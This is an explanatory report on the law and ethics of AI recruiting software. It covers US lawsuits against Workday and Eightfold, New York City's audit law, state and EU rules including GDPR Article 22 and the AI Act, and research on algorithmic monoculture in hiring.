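LinkedIn's Diversity Nudges, which suggest changes to a recruiter's filters, are easier to defend legally than its earlier re-ranking because the suggested changes apply to everyone in the search. Shuffling tied candidates carries little legal risk for the same reason.

The 1991 ban doesn't mention age or disability. The Supreme Court held in General Dynamics v. Cline (2004) that the federal age law allows an employer to favour older workers over younger ones. The federal disability law doesn't allow claims of discrimination for not being disabled. Federal law therefore leaves room to move applicants over 50 up a list, though some states, such as New York, also protect younger workers.

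### Mobley v. Workday

The most important American case on recruiting software is against a vendor, Workday, whose human resources software is used by more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley sued the company in February 2023. He is Black, over 40 and disabled, and he claimed that its algorithm discriminated against him on all three grounds (WSB-TV, *Workday faces lawsuit over AI bias in job application screenings*, 2026). He also alleged that the software blocked him from more than 100 jobs before employers could consider him (Hale, *Workday accused of AI bias in job screening*, 2026).

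Workday replied that it was not Mobley's employer and had rejected nobody. But the federal statutes define "employer" to include an employer's agents, and in July 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case to continue on the theory that Workday was such an agent. Mobley alleged that employers had delegated to Workday a task they traditionally perform themselves, deciding which applicants to reject. One of his rejections had arrived in the middle of the night, less than an hour after he applied, which made it plausible that no person had looked at his application. Lin dismissed a separate claim that Workday was an employment agency. At this stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling allows Mobley to try to prove his claim but does not establish how the software works.

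On 16 May 2025 the judge preliminarily certified a collective action on the age discrimination claims, an early step that allows lawyers to notify possible members. People must opt in to a collective action, while a class action includes everyone who fits its definition unless they opt out. More than 15,000 people have joined.

On 22 June 2026 the judge in a California lawsuit over alleged bias in Workday's job screening tools refused to dismiss most of the plaintiffs' newer claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California's anti-discrimination law can apply even to applicants outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere, because Workday allegedly acted from its California headquarters. The plaintiffs may also argue that the software detects disability through proxies such as career gaps. The judge dismissed a claim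 about Asian American applicants because the plaintiffs had not followed the right procedure to add it. Workday called the claims false and said that its technology considers only job qualifications.

The plaintiffs then asked to proceed as a class action, as BIN's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reported in September. Workday opposed this on 10 November and asked the judge to break up the age collective, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026). The plaintiffs challenge three features. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a vacancy, Spotlight measures how well an application fits, and Fetch finds past applicants for recruiters. Workday argues that two different companies built the features, that each customer decides whether to switch them on, and that no evidence shows they scored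 most of the 15,000.

Two of Workday's other points show how hard such cases are to prove. The data that the plaintiffs obtained contain no ages, so their expert did not analyse age. The company also says that applicants reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that used a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that did not. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because most applications end in one of those two ways. A useful analysis would compare rejection rates for older and younger applicants at each kind of employer, which is impossible without their ages.

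Judge Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she breaks up the collective, its members would have to sue individually, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026). No court has yet found that Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### The suit against Eightfold

Eightfold AI sells software that scores job candidates. In Kistler v. Eightfold AI, a proposed class action filed in a California court in January 2026, the plaintiffs claim that the company is a consumer reporting agency under the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act and a similar California law, like the firms that sell credit reports and background checks. The plaintiffs, who don't allege discrimination, say Eightfold gathers data about applicants, including from social media profiles, and turns it into a score of how likely each person is to succeed.

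If that is right, the federal act would require an employer to tell an applicant that it will obtain a report and to get written permission. Before rejecting the applicant because of the report, the employer would have to supply a copy, and the applicant could dispute errors with the agency. According to Mills's account of the lawsuits, the plaintiffs say that applicants received no notice of the scored profile and had no way to challenge it. The plaintiffs wouldn't need to know anyone's race or age to prove this, which avoids the problem that Mobley's lawyers face.

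When the suit was filed, Eightfold said that it does not scrape social media and that it works with data that candidates share or its customers provide. This matters legally because a tool that only processes an employer's own applications looks less like an agency compiling reports on people. When Mills described the case in October 2026, the court had not decided whether the act applies.

### New York City's Local Law 144

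Since July 2023, New York City has forbidden employers to use an automated tool in hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested it within the past year. The employer has to publish a summary of the results and notify candidates at least ten business days before using the tool.

The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for each combination of the two. If the tool selects people, the auditor compares selection rates. If it gives scores, the auditor compares scoring rates, meaning the share of each group that scores above the overall median.

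| Group | Applicants | Above the median | Ratio in the audit | In the top 40 | Ratio in the top 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 160 | 86 | 1.00 | 26 | 1.00 |
| White women | 100 | 51 | 0.95 | 10 | 0.62 |
| Black men | 60 | 27 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.21 |
| Black women | 80 | 36 | 0.84 | 2 | 0.15 |

Every ratio in the published audit is above 0.8, even though the recruiter contacts 1 in 40 Black women and about 1 in 6 white men. The median is a poor cutoff for a tool that people use to find the top tenth of candidates.

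The law has other gaps. It sets no minimum ratio for a tool, and it leaves out age and disability. Auditors can't infer race or sex when it's missing, so they only report how many people they excluded. The city's rules apply only to people who have applied, which exempts candidate recommenders used in sourcing. In screening, they cover a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human decision.

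Employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that definition. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright, Roxana Muenster and colleagues report that 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and notices to candidates from 13. Outsiders can't tell whether the others broke the law or decided that it didn't cover them.

In a December 2025 audit, the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of the law ineffective. The city's consumer and worker protection department had misrouted complaints and reviewed employers superficially. It had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 possible violations among the same companies. Mills reports that the department has investigated on its own initiative since January 2026 and has issued its first real fines, which can reach $1,500 per violation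 per day.

### State rules in December 2026

| State | Rule | Status |
|---|---|---|
| California | Civil rights rules on automated decisions in employment | In force since 1 October 2025 |
| California | Privacy rules on automated decisions | Apply from 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois | HB 3773, amending the Human Rights Act | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Colorado | SB 26-189 | Applies from 1 January 2027 |
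| Connecticut | SB 5 | In force since 1 October 2026 |

California's civil rights rules confirm that the state's anti-discrimination law covers automated systems and the agents who run them for employers. The rules require employers to keep the relevant data for four years. They also let a court consider whether an employer tested for bias, which gives employers a reason to run audits that their lawyers might otherwise discourage for fear of creating evidence.

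An Illinois law forbids employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect in hiring, even if they didn't intend to discriminate. It also bars them from using ZIP codes as a proxy for a protected attribute and requires them to tell people when they use AI. According to Mills, Connecticut's law prevents employers from citing their use of AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 but repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026, before it took effect (LawFuel, *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act*, 2026). *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares the new law with California's privacy rules, which start on the same day. California's rules apply only to larger businesses and those that trade heavily in personal data, and only when software substantially replaces human judgement. A human reviewer takes a decision outside the rules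 only if that person knows how to interpret the output, examines it along with other relevant information, and has the power to change the result. A recruiter who carefully reads the 25 top-ranked CVs may meet this test for those applicants but is unlikely to meet it for the applicant ranked ninetieth.

Colorado's law has no size threshold and covers any tool whose output is more than a trivial factor in a decision and affects the outcome. That would include most rankings that recruiters actually use. Employers must announce the tool beforehand. After a rejection, they must describe in plain language what part it played and explain how to correct factual errors in the data, though candidates can't demand a correction of the score itself.

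California gives people a right to opt out of automated decisions or to appeal them to a human, with an exception for hiring. An employer need not offer either option if it uses the software solely to assess ability to do the job, and the software works for that purpose and doesn't unlawfully discriminate. An employer relying on this exception will need evidence that the software meets the last two conditions.

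How strictly Colorado will enforce its law is uncertain. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that enforcement was suspended after Elon Musk's company xAI sued over the earlier law in April. The state's draft rules of 6 October keep the January date, but its attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026), the US Chamber of Commerce objects that this promise is not binding and asks for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties taking effect.

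## What does European law require?

Three bodies of European law apply at once: equality law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the AI Act. Together they give employers somewhat more room than American law to reorder a list of candidates by sex, but they control candidate data and automated rankings much more tightly. An American employer that reorders a list this way could face claims from the men it moves down.

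A hypothetical case shows how these requirements fit together. A logistics firm in Hamburg buys a candidate recommender to fill supervisor posts. About 500 people apply for each post. The software ranks them, and a recruiter opens the top 25 applications and invites ten people to interview. Over a year, women make up 40% of applicants but only 20% of those ranked in the top 25.

### Equality law

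EU directives forbid hiring discrimination based on sex, racial or ethnic origin, religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, and each member state has written them into its own law. These rules bind the employer even if a vendor wrote the software.

Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably on one of these grounds, and the applicant does not have to prove intent. In Dekker (1990), the EU's highest court, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, whether or not the employer was at fault. The same reasoning would probably apply if the Hamburg firm's software had learned to mark down CVs that mention maternity leave. The firm would have almost no defence, because the law allows direct discrimination only in narrow cases, such as a genuine requirement of the job.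 Age is the main exception, since national law can allow employers to treat people differently by age if this serves a legitimate aim.

A penalty for career gaps is different, because men have gaps too. It would be indirect discrimination, meaning a neutral criterion that puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the firm could justify it. The firm would have to prove that the criterion is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim, such as lower staff turnover. If the vendor could retrain the model to ignore gaps, and the people it then picked stayed nearly as long, the firm would struggle to show that penalising gaps is necessary. In Europe the employer has to show that there was no better alternative, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to propose one.

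European law has no four-fifths rule. Courts accept statistics, but an applicant can also argue that a criterion is by its nature likely to disadvantage a group. This second argument is useful in ethnicity cases because few European employers have figures on ethnicity.

The law also shifts the burden of proof. Once applicants establish facts that suggest discrimination, the employer has to prove that there was none. Those facts are hard to get. Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, applied twice to a German company that rejected her without an interview or a reason. The CJEU ruled in 2012 that she had no right to know whether the company had hired someone else, but that a refusal to disclose any information could count towards a presumption of discrimination. An employer that cannot explain why its software ranked an applicant low takes a similar risk. The Dutch equality body's ruling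 against Meta, which rested on nine test advertisements, suggests that the threshold for a presumption can be low.

### Positive action and re-ranking

The directives allow positive action, meaning measures that compensate for a group's disadvantages. Four CJEU rulings on public employers show its limits.

| Ruling | Rule under review | Result | Closest equivalent in a ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
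| Kalanke (1995) | Where women are under-represented, an equally qualified woman automatically wins | Unlawful | Women win every tie |
| Marschall (1997) | The same, unless reasons specific to the man tip the balance | Lawful | Women win ties, but a recruiter can decide otherwise |
| Badeck (2000) | Qualified women have guaranteed interviews where women are under-represented | Lawful | Qualified women have guaranteed places on the interview list |
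| Abrahamsson (2000) | A sufficiently qualified woman gets the job ahead of a better-qualified man | Unlawful | A woman gets the offer despite a lower score |

Badeck is the case closest to a recommender. The CJEU reasoned that the interview rule did not decide who got the job and only gave qualified women further opportunities. The Hamburg firm could therefore defend a minimum share of women among its interviewees more easily than an American firm could. DetGreedy, LinkedIn's re-ranking algorithm, would still be a poor fit because it applies its minimums automatically, without checking whether the women it moves up are qualified or considering a man's circumstances. The rule in Badeck also came from a state law on public jobs, whereas a private firm would have to rely on the German equality act, which permits suitable and proportionate measures. It would be safer to keep the original 25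 and also open the applications of the next few qualified women, so that no man loses his place.

Re-ranking by ethnicity would be even harder, because the firm would need a lawful way to hold every applicant's ethnicity and use it to choose among them. The AI Act allows the use of such data to detect and correct bias only under strict conditions, and this permission probably does not cover ranking applicants.

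### A lawful basis for candidates' data

Equality law applies to the firm's decisions, while the GDPR applies as soon as the firm receives a CV. Every use of personal data needs one of six lawful bases. Consent is one of them, but the EDPB's guidelines call it problematic for current and future employees because they can hardly refuse it. An applicant could also withdraw consent halfway through the process.

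The firm can usually process applicants' data on the basis that it needs to take steps at their request before entering a contract. That basis doesn't cover someone whose profile the software found on a networking site, because that person requested nothing. The firm would instead need a legitimate interest that outweighs the person's own interests, and it would have to tell the person where it got the data and respect an objection.

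Under the GDPR's principle of purpose limitation, a firm that collected CVs to fill a vacancy cannot let the vendor use them for an incompatible purpose, and building a product for other customers may well be one. The GDPR's data minimisation principle means the firm should not feed the ranking model a date of birth or a photograph that the job does not require. The British regulator's audits found vendors failing on purpose limitation in particular.

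The GDPR sets no retention period for applications, so practice varies with national law. In Germany, rejected applicants normally have two months to claim discrimination, and many employers keep applications for about six months in case of a lawsuit. The Dutch regulator advises keeping them for no more than four weeks after the procedure ends, or up to a year if the candidate agrees. French guidance allows two years from the last contact. A recommender that searches past applicants across Europe needs either a separate time limit for each country or the shortest limit for all of them.

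Applicants can request a copy of their personal data, which the employer must normally provide within a month. The CJEU held in 2017 that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, so a recruiter's notes and the software's match score should count as well as the CV. American applicants in the Workday case had to sue to get such records. The European Commission's 2025 proposal to amend the GDPR could narrow the European right by letting companies refuse requests that people abuse for purposes other than protecting their data. An employer might use this ground to refuse an applicant who is looking for evidence of discrimination. Turki reports on a European Trade Union Institute study that concludes the proposal weakens employees' data protection rights.

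### When a score is the decision

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The recitals give "e-recruiting practices without any human intervention" as an example. Vendors usually respond that their software only recommends and a person decides.

In *Case C‑634/21* (2023), the CJEU rejected a similar answer from SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA had said that its customers, not the agency, made the decisions. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked the agency for her data, it gave her the score and a broad outline of the method but refused to disclose the factors and their weights.

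The CJEU set three conditions for Article 22 to apply. There must be a decision, it must be based solely on automated processing, and it must significantly affect the person. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and profiling by software met the second condition. The third depended on how lenders used the score, and the German court had found that banks refused loans to applicants with poor scores in almost all cases. The CJEU concluded that producing the score was itself an automated decision because the lender "draws strongly" on it.

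The CJEU was also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted, the agency would not have to explain its score, and the bank could not, because it did not know how the agency had calculated the score. Recruiting has the same gap when a vendor scores people with its own model and the employer sees only the result.

The ruling makes Article 22 a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent. When the company relies on a contract or consent, the person must be able to give their point of view, contest the decision and get a human to intervene.

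### Does a ranked list count?

The CJEU does not appear to have applied this test to a ranked list of applicants, so what follows is an interpretation. At the Hamburg firm, the result of the test probably differs between applicants for the same job.

| Applicants | What the recruiter does | Likely position under Article 22 |
|---|---|---|
| Removed by a hard filter, such as a missing licence | Never sees them | Automated decision |
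| Ranks 26 to 500 | Never opens the application | Probably an automated decision |
| Ranks 11 to 25 | Reads the CV and rejects the person | Depends on how far the recruiter relied on the score |
| Ranks 1 to 10 | Reads the CV and invites the person | Little reason to complain |

Applicants ranked 26 to 500 resemble the people whom banks refused, because a low rank almost always leads to rejection. The firm could reply that a rank is not a forecast about one person, since the same CV might rank 20th in a weaker field, and that its recruiter is free to scroll down. The second argument is weak if the recruiter never does so. The firm's records would settle much of this, since they show how often applicants ranked below 25th have their applications opened or receive an invitation.

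The recruiter does read the CVs ranked 11 to 25, but in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, participants who could read the CVs still copied the software's bias. An employer should therefore not assume that a quick look at each CV takes the decision outside Article 22.

The law is harder to apply to sourcing and job recommendations. A person who never appears in a recruiter's search also loses a chance, but it is difficult to identify the decision responsible, and a court might find the effect of one missed search too small for the law to apply.

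If Article 22 applies, the firm needs an exception. European regulators accept in their guidelines on automated decisions that an employer with tens of thousands of applications may need software to produce a shortlist. The firm receives 500 applications per post, which a person could read in a few days, so its case is weaker. The proposed amendment would help the firm, because the Commission wanted an automated decision to count as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* in October 2026 that the member states were about to negotiate the package with the European Parliament. Until the two agree, the present Article 22 remains in force.

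### What an explanation has to contain

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerned what an applicant can learn about an automated decision. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The company that scored her told her only that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, and the information it supplied suggested that her credit was very good.

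The CJEU held that she had a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The person has to be able to understand which of their data the software used and how. The court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

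The Hamburg firm could tell an applicant that she ranked 140th and would have ranked 18th without a fourteen-month gap on her CV. If the system uses a language model, the vendor can work this out by rerunning it with an edited CV, ideally several times because the answers can vary. The explanation would be useful to her but awkward for the firm, because it comes close to proving the criterion, as she would need to do in an indirect discrimination claim.

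Vendors will often object that their model is a trade secret. The CJEU rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access in such cases. A company that claims a trade secret has to give the information to the regulator or court, which decides how much the applicant can see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's data. This is likely with rankings, because an applicant's rank depends on the other applicants' CVs.

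### Why the AI Act calls recruiting software high-risk

Whether Article 22 applies depends on how recruiters use a ranking, whereas a tool's classification under the AI Act depends mainly on what the vendor built it to do. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes AI systems for recruiting or selecting people, in particular for placing targeted job advertisements, filtering applications and evaluating candidates. The European Commission's *Employment*, a page of examples, explains that these uses are high-risk because such systems can perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination and affect people's livelihoods.

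| Tool | High-risk? | The Commission's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking of applicants for a recruiter | Yes | Its scores are a primary input to the decision |
| Search for candidates on networking sites and CV databases | Yes | It filters who comes into consideration |
| Targeted job advertisements on social media | Yes | It affects who learns of a vacancy |
| Employment agency's tool that suggests vacancies to job seekers | Yes | It influences which jobs people see and who gets referred |
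| Job finder whose results only the candidate sees | No | The candidate controls it, outside the selection process |
| Software that organises CVs in a searchable database | No | It performs a narrow task |

DLA Piper's *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* explains that a system can be high-risk if its output heavily influences who advances, even if a recruiter is formally responsible for the final decision. The European Commission published the guidelines it discusses, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), in May.

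The last two rows of the table are the most doubtful. A job board's recommender shows its results to the candidate, but employers often pay the board, and the audits in China found that such boards treat men and women differently. It is unclear how much control the candidate must have for the exclusion to apply. CV parsing also matters more than the Commission assumes. If the software misreads a foreign diploma, the applicant may never appear in a recruiter's search.

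### What vendors and employers have to do

The AI Act calls the vendor the provider and the employer the deployer. The provider has most of the obligations. It must manage risks throughout the system's life, keep technical documentation, and examine its training and test data for biases. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. A vendor that trained its model on American CVs would have to check whether it interprets German apprenticeships correctly. The system must record events automatically, come with instructions that describe its accuracy and known risks, and be designed so that a person can overrule it.

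Under the AI Act, providers of recruiting software check their own compliance, with no outside body involved. They also don't have to publish the impact ratios that New York City requires. Applicants and journalists will therefore learn little about a tool's bias from what the Act makes public, although regulators can demand the documentation.

Article 26 sets out the employer's duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 26*). The Hamburg firm would have to follow the vendor's instructions, monitor how the system works, and make sure any data it supplies are relevant and representative for the purpose. It would also have to keep the logs for at least six months, which may be longer than it keeps the applications. Identifying applicants by code in the logs would reduce the conflict with the GDPR but not remove it.

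The firm would also have to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. This may achieve little if they look only at the top of the list. They would have a better chance of noticing good applicants ranked too low if they regularly read 20 random applications from below rank 25.

The firm must tell candidates that it uses a high-risk system on them. It must also tell employees and their representatives before it puts such a system into use at the workplace, and RTR's *Deployer obligations*, guidance from the Austrian regulator, confirms that this duty covers recruiting tools. Article 86 gives a person who suffers a significant adverse decision the right to a clear explanation of the part the system played. Unlike the right in the Dun & Bradstreet ruling, this one applies even when the decision isn't fully automated, so it could help the applicants ranked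 11 to 25.

An employer can also become a provider without intending to. If the Hamburg firm used a general-purpose chatbot to rank applicants, it would have changed the chatbot's purpose to a high-risk one and could take on all the provider's duties. The chatbot's developer would normally have to give the firm information and technical access, but under the amended Article 25 it can avoid this duty by stating clearly that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

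### When the duties apply

The high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them because the technical standards and the national authorities were not ready.

| Date | What applies to recruiting |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Ban on certain practices, including software that infers emotions at the workplace |
| 27 July 2026 | Permission to use special category data against bias; a softer duty to support staff's AI literacy |
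| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for providers and deployers |
| 2 August 2030 | High-risk duties for older systems intended for public authorities |

The Commission's guidelines extend the ban on inferring emotions to job candidates, so a video interview tool that scores enthusiasm from facial expressions is already unlawful. The omnibus did not postpone Article 86 of the Act itself, but it postponed the high-risk classification that Article 86 depends on, so candidates probably cannot use the article before December 2027.

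The duties may not apply to many tools even then. A system already on the market before 2 December 2027 falls under the rules only if its design changes significantly after that date. According to the recitals of the European Union's amending regulation, a tool's market date is when the vendor first sold that type and model. The Hamburg firm could therefore buy an unchanged tool in 2029 and owe candidates no notice under the AI Act. This gives vendors a reason to release products early and then avoid changing them.

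Recommenders change, however, so it matters what counts as a significant change in design. Monthly retraining on new clicks may not count. Replacing the underlying language model probably should, since audits have found that successive models from the same developer can favour different groups.

From December 2027, breaches of the high-risk duties can cost up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small and mid-sized companies, the limit is the lower figure. Equality law and the GDPR already apply in full, and the GDPR's maximum fines are larger, at €20 million or 4%.

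### How the United Kingdom differs

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but it has since rewritten Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026, a decision is solely automated if it has no meaningful human involvement. An employer may make such decisions on most lawful bases, including its legitimate interests, provided it tells people about the decisions and lets them comment, get human intervention and contest the result.

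If the Hamburg firm moved to Leeds, it could let software reject the 475 applicants below rank 25 without showing that this was necessary for a contract. It would need to tell them about the automated decision and deal with their objections. The British regulator found that many employers were probably automating rejections without realising it, which suggests that some neither told applicants nor dealt with their objections.

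The older, stricter approach still applies to special category data. If a significant automated decision rests even partly on such data, the employer generally needs explicit consent or a legal basis in the public interest. This could cover more recruiting software than employers expect, because CVs can include church volunteering, trade union posts and sick leave. British courts may consider the SCHUFA ruling but do not have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after Brexit.

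Britain's Equality Act 2010 has the same basic structure as the EU directives but leaves less room for re-ranking. An employer may prefer a candidate from a disadvantaged or under-represented group only if that person is as qualified as the other candidate, and it must not have a policy of favouring the group. A standing minimum for women on every candidate list looks like such a policy. Disability is an exception. The Act allows employers to treat disabled people more favourably than non-disabled people, so an employer may guarantee interviews to disabled applicants who meet the job's requirements.

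Measuring bias is easier in Britain than in the EU. The Data Protection Act 2018 lets employers use data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation without consent to monitor equality, as long as they don't use the data for decisions about particular people. Britain has no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, but a British vendor that sells its recommender to a firm in Hamburg must still comply with it.

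## What is owed to candidates beyond the law, and by whom?

A recruiting system can be legal and still treat a candidate badly. Suppose an employer's software can't read two-column CVs and scrambles the work history in them. If such CVs are equally common in every group, the problem won't show up in a bias audit. In most American states the employer has probably broken no law, and a well-qualified applicant will never learn why they weren't called.

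### What a candidate can reasonably expect

If the applicant had known that software would rank her, she could have sent a plainer CV or asked for a person to read it. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga (2024), in *Fairness, AI & recruitment*, a review of research, link applicants' unease about such software partly to how little they know about it. There is a good objection to a notice that says only that the employer uses screening software. When most employers use it, the notice gives her nothing to act on, and it may change who applies. In the web developer experiment described earlier, men were less likely to finish the interview when they expected software to assess it. A notice would be more helpful if it named the stage where software ranks people and the kinds of information it uses. But He and colleagues, who studied job seekers' posts on Reddit, warn that such detail also helps people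 who know how to game the software.

She might also expect a chance to correct errors and contest the result, since she is the person most likely to spot a mistake in her own record. The objection is that reviews take time. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the American vendor pymetrics, an average position drew 2,404 applications and the software advised against 42% of them. If all those people asked for a ten-minute review, a recruiter would need about 168 hours per position. Correcting facts takes much less time than reviewing judgments, though. An employer could show every applicant the work history its software had extracted and ask her to confirm it before she applies, which would catch the scrambled CV with almost no extra work. For judgments, He and colleagues propose a "right to be an exception", under which a person reviews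 unusual cases and applicants can explain, for instance, a criminal charge that a court dismissed. Some people would abuse this, so someone would have to check the explanations.

Candidates also have an interest in not being profiled more than the job requires. Some tools infer personality from social media, and a person who needs work can hardly refuse. Rigotti and Fosch-Villaronga add that people on professional networks can't easily vary what they disclose to suit the audience. But extra data can help people whose CVs undersell them, as the founders of pymetrics hoped. Applicants play the company's short online games, which measure traits such as attention to risk. However, behaviour in a game also reflects a person's circumstances. Sarah Bana, one of the researchers who studied the company, told Smith (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring*, that risk aversion looks very different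 for someone at the poverty line. This strengthens the earlier case for expecting employers to show that each piece of data is relevant to the job.

The last expectation is that employers judge people on grounds relevant to the job. Losing to a better-suited person is easier to accept than losing because of the column layout of a résumé. One objection is that recruiters have always acted on hunches, and a seemingly irrelevant signal may predict performance. In 2022, the philosopher Kathleen Creel and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman agreed that an arbitrary decision is not usually a moral wrong in itself. But they argued that it becomes one when many employers rely on the same algorithm, or on algorithms built from the same data, because the same person can then lose a wide range of opportunities for no good reason.

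### Refused everywhere

Sharing one model makes a bigger difference with ten employers than with the five in the earlier example. If each rejects half its applicants, about 0.1% of people get ten rejections when the employers decide independently, and 50% do when they share one decision. Researchers call a market that relies on shared software an algorithmic monoculture. Recruiting has moved some way towards one. By May 2023, more than 60% of the Fortune 100 used algorithms from one vendor, HireVue.

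Hedden and Raghavan (2026) reply in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* that sharing software doesn't change the number of jobs. If ten employers each fill one job from the same ranked list, the first hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on, so ten people find work, as they would with ten separate lists. The calculation above assumes that independent employers would hire far more people in total.

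This answers the worry about total unemployment, but screening software often uses a fixed cut-off, so sharing it can reduce the number of people whom at least one recruiter considers. Hedden and Raghavan think this reduction matters little unless it changes who gets a job, though they concede that an interview gives practice and confidence. In a manuscript they discuss, Creel argues that people shut out everywhere could reasonably object to the arrangement if a cheap alternative would exclude fewer people rather than merely different people. She proposes that each firm add some randomness to its screening.

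Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires giving less qualified people a chance. They also point out that a good algorithm would respond to new credentials and experience, so it need not exclude the same people every year. Neither point applies to the applicant with the two-column CV, because she is qualified and the software keeps making the same error. The case for varied systems is therefore strongest where software makes mistakes that applicants can't see or fix.

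Bommasani and colleagues measured shared rejection in pymetrics's hiring records from December 2018 to December 2022, which cover about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. For each job, pymetrics trained a model on games played by at least 50 current employees, and the model either recommended an applicant or did not. They treated "do not recommend" as a rejection because employers seldom consider such people further.

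Of the people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation, and of those who applied to ten, 4% got none. If each decision had been independent at the average rejection rate of 42%, the figures would have been roughly 3% and 0.02%. The study's own baseline, which uses each position's rejection rate, was also significantly lower than the real figures for every number of applications. This is partly because pymetrics reuses a person's game results for 330 days, so poor results from one session can affect almost a year of applications.

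The data do not show that the software was wrong about these people. Someone who suits few jobs would also get many rejections from independent recruiters, and the researchers had no separate measure of ability. They compared the results with the 83,000 fictitious applications that Kline, Rose and Walters sent to large American firms, where the pattern of rejections matched what independent decisions would produce. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the experimenters designed those CVs to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that could lead employers to reject the same applicants.

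In a simulation, Pymetrics tested 939 of its real applicants with 495 of its models, and every applicant got at least 52 recommendations. But most people apply to only a few jobs. When the simulated applicants applied more widely, though still to plausible jobs, they had to submit 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%. Ten would have been enough if the models' decisions had been independent of one another.

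### What employers lose

Using the same software can also harm the employers that choose it. In a 2021 model by Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, two firms hire one person each, in random order. Each firm can use its own algorithm or a slightly more accurate one that both can buy.

In an invented example based on their model, three applicants are worth 2, 1 and 0 points. With a firm's own algorithm, each pair of applicants in the wrong order halves a ranking's probability, so the best applicant comes first 57% of the time. With the vendor's algorithm, each such pair multiplies the probability by 0.46 instead of 0.5, so the best applicant comes first 60% of the time.

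| Who buys the vendor's algorithm | Average value of this firm's hire |
|---|---|
| Neither firm | 1.242 |
| Only this firm | 1.277 |
| Only the other firm | 1.229 |
| Both firms | 1.236 |

Each firm does better by buying the shared ranking, whatever the other firm does, yet both end up slightly worse off than if neither had bought it. When that ranking puts the best applicant last, both firms miss that person, who might have placed higher in a second, independent ranking.

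The loss in the example is under 0.5%, and Hedden and Raghavan (the same Raghavan) describe the gap in the original model as modest too. They add that recruiters using separate methods also make similar mistakes, such as underrating people with foreign accents. A vendor could also combine many independent scores into one, which did best in their simulations with 1,000 candidates. Separate algorithms came a close second, and an ordinary shared algorithm did worst. But few vendors would have a reason to pay for dozens of independent assessments.

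They take more seriously the objection that a shared platform may stop showing a profile if the first few recruiters scroll past it, so that nobody discovers the person was a good candidate. With several separate systems, another may still show the profile. In simulations where every user picked the option that looked best so far, separate systems identified the better option more often than a shared one.

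Bana recommends that employers regularly let a random subset of applicants through the first stage and see how they fare. This would test the software and give a few people it always rejects a chance with a recruiter.

### What job seekers find unfair

Applicants can't detect shared rejection because they see only their own results. Their complaints are mostly about how employers treat them. He et al. used a classifier that flagged 28,567 (13%) of 216,441 r/jobs posts from 2019 to 2023 as being about fairness, then analysed 870 by hand. They grouped the complaints into four themes, which the table compares with what engineers usually measure.

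| Theme | Examples from job seekers | What engineers usually measure |
|---|---|---|
| Personal traits | Appearance, children, living in another city | Gaps by sex and race |
| Interaction with the system | CV design, an early or late interview slot, opting out of AI assessment | Results after a person's data enter the system |
| Misread qualifications | A short job in a bad workplace, weak references, introversion | Agreement with past hiring decisions |
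| Power | Silence, late or vague rejections, promoted vacancies that don't fit | Clicks and relevance |

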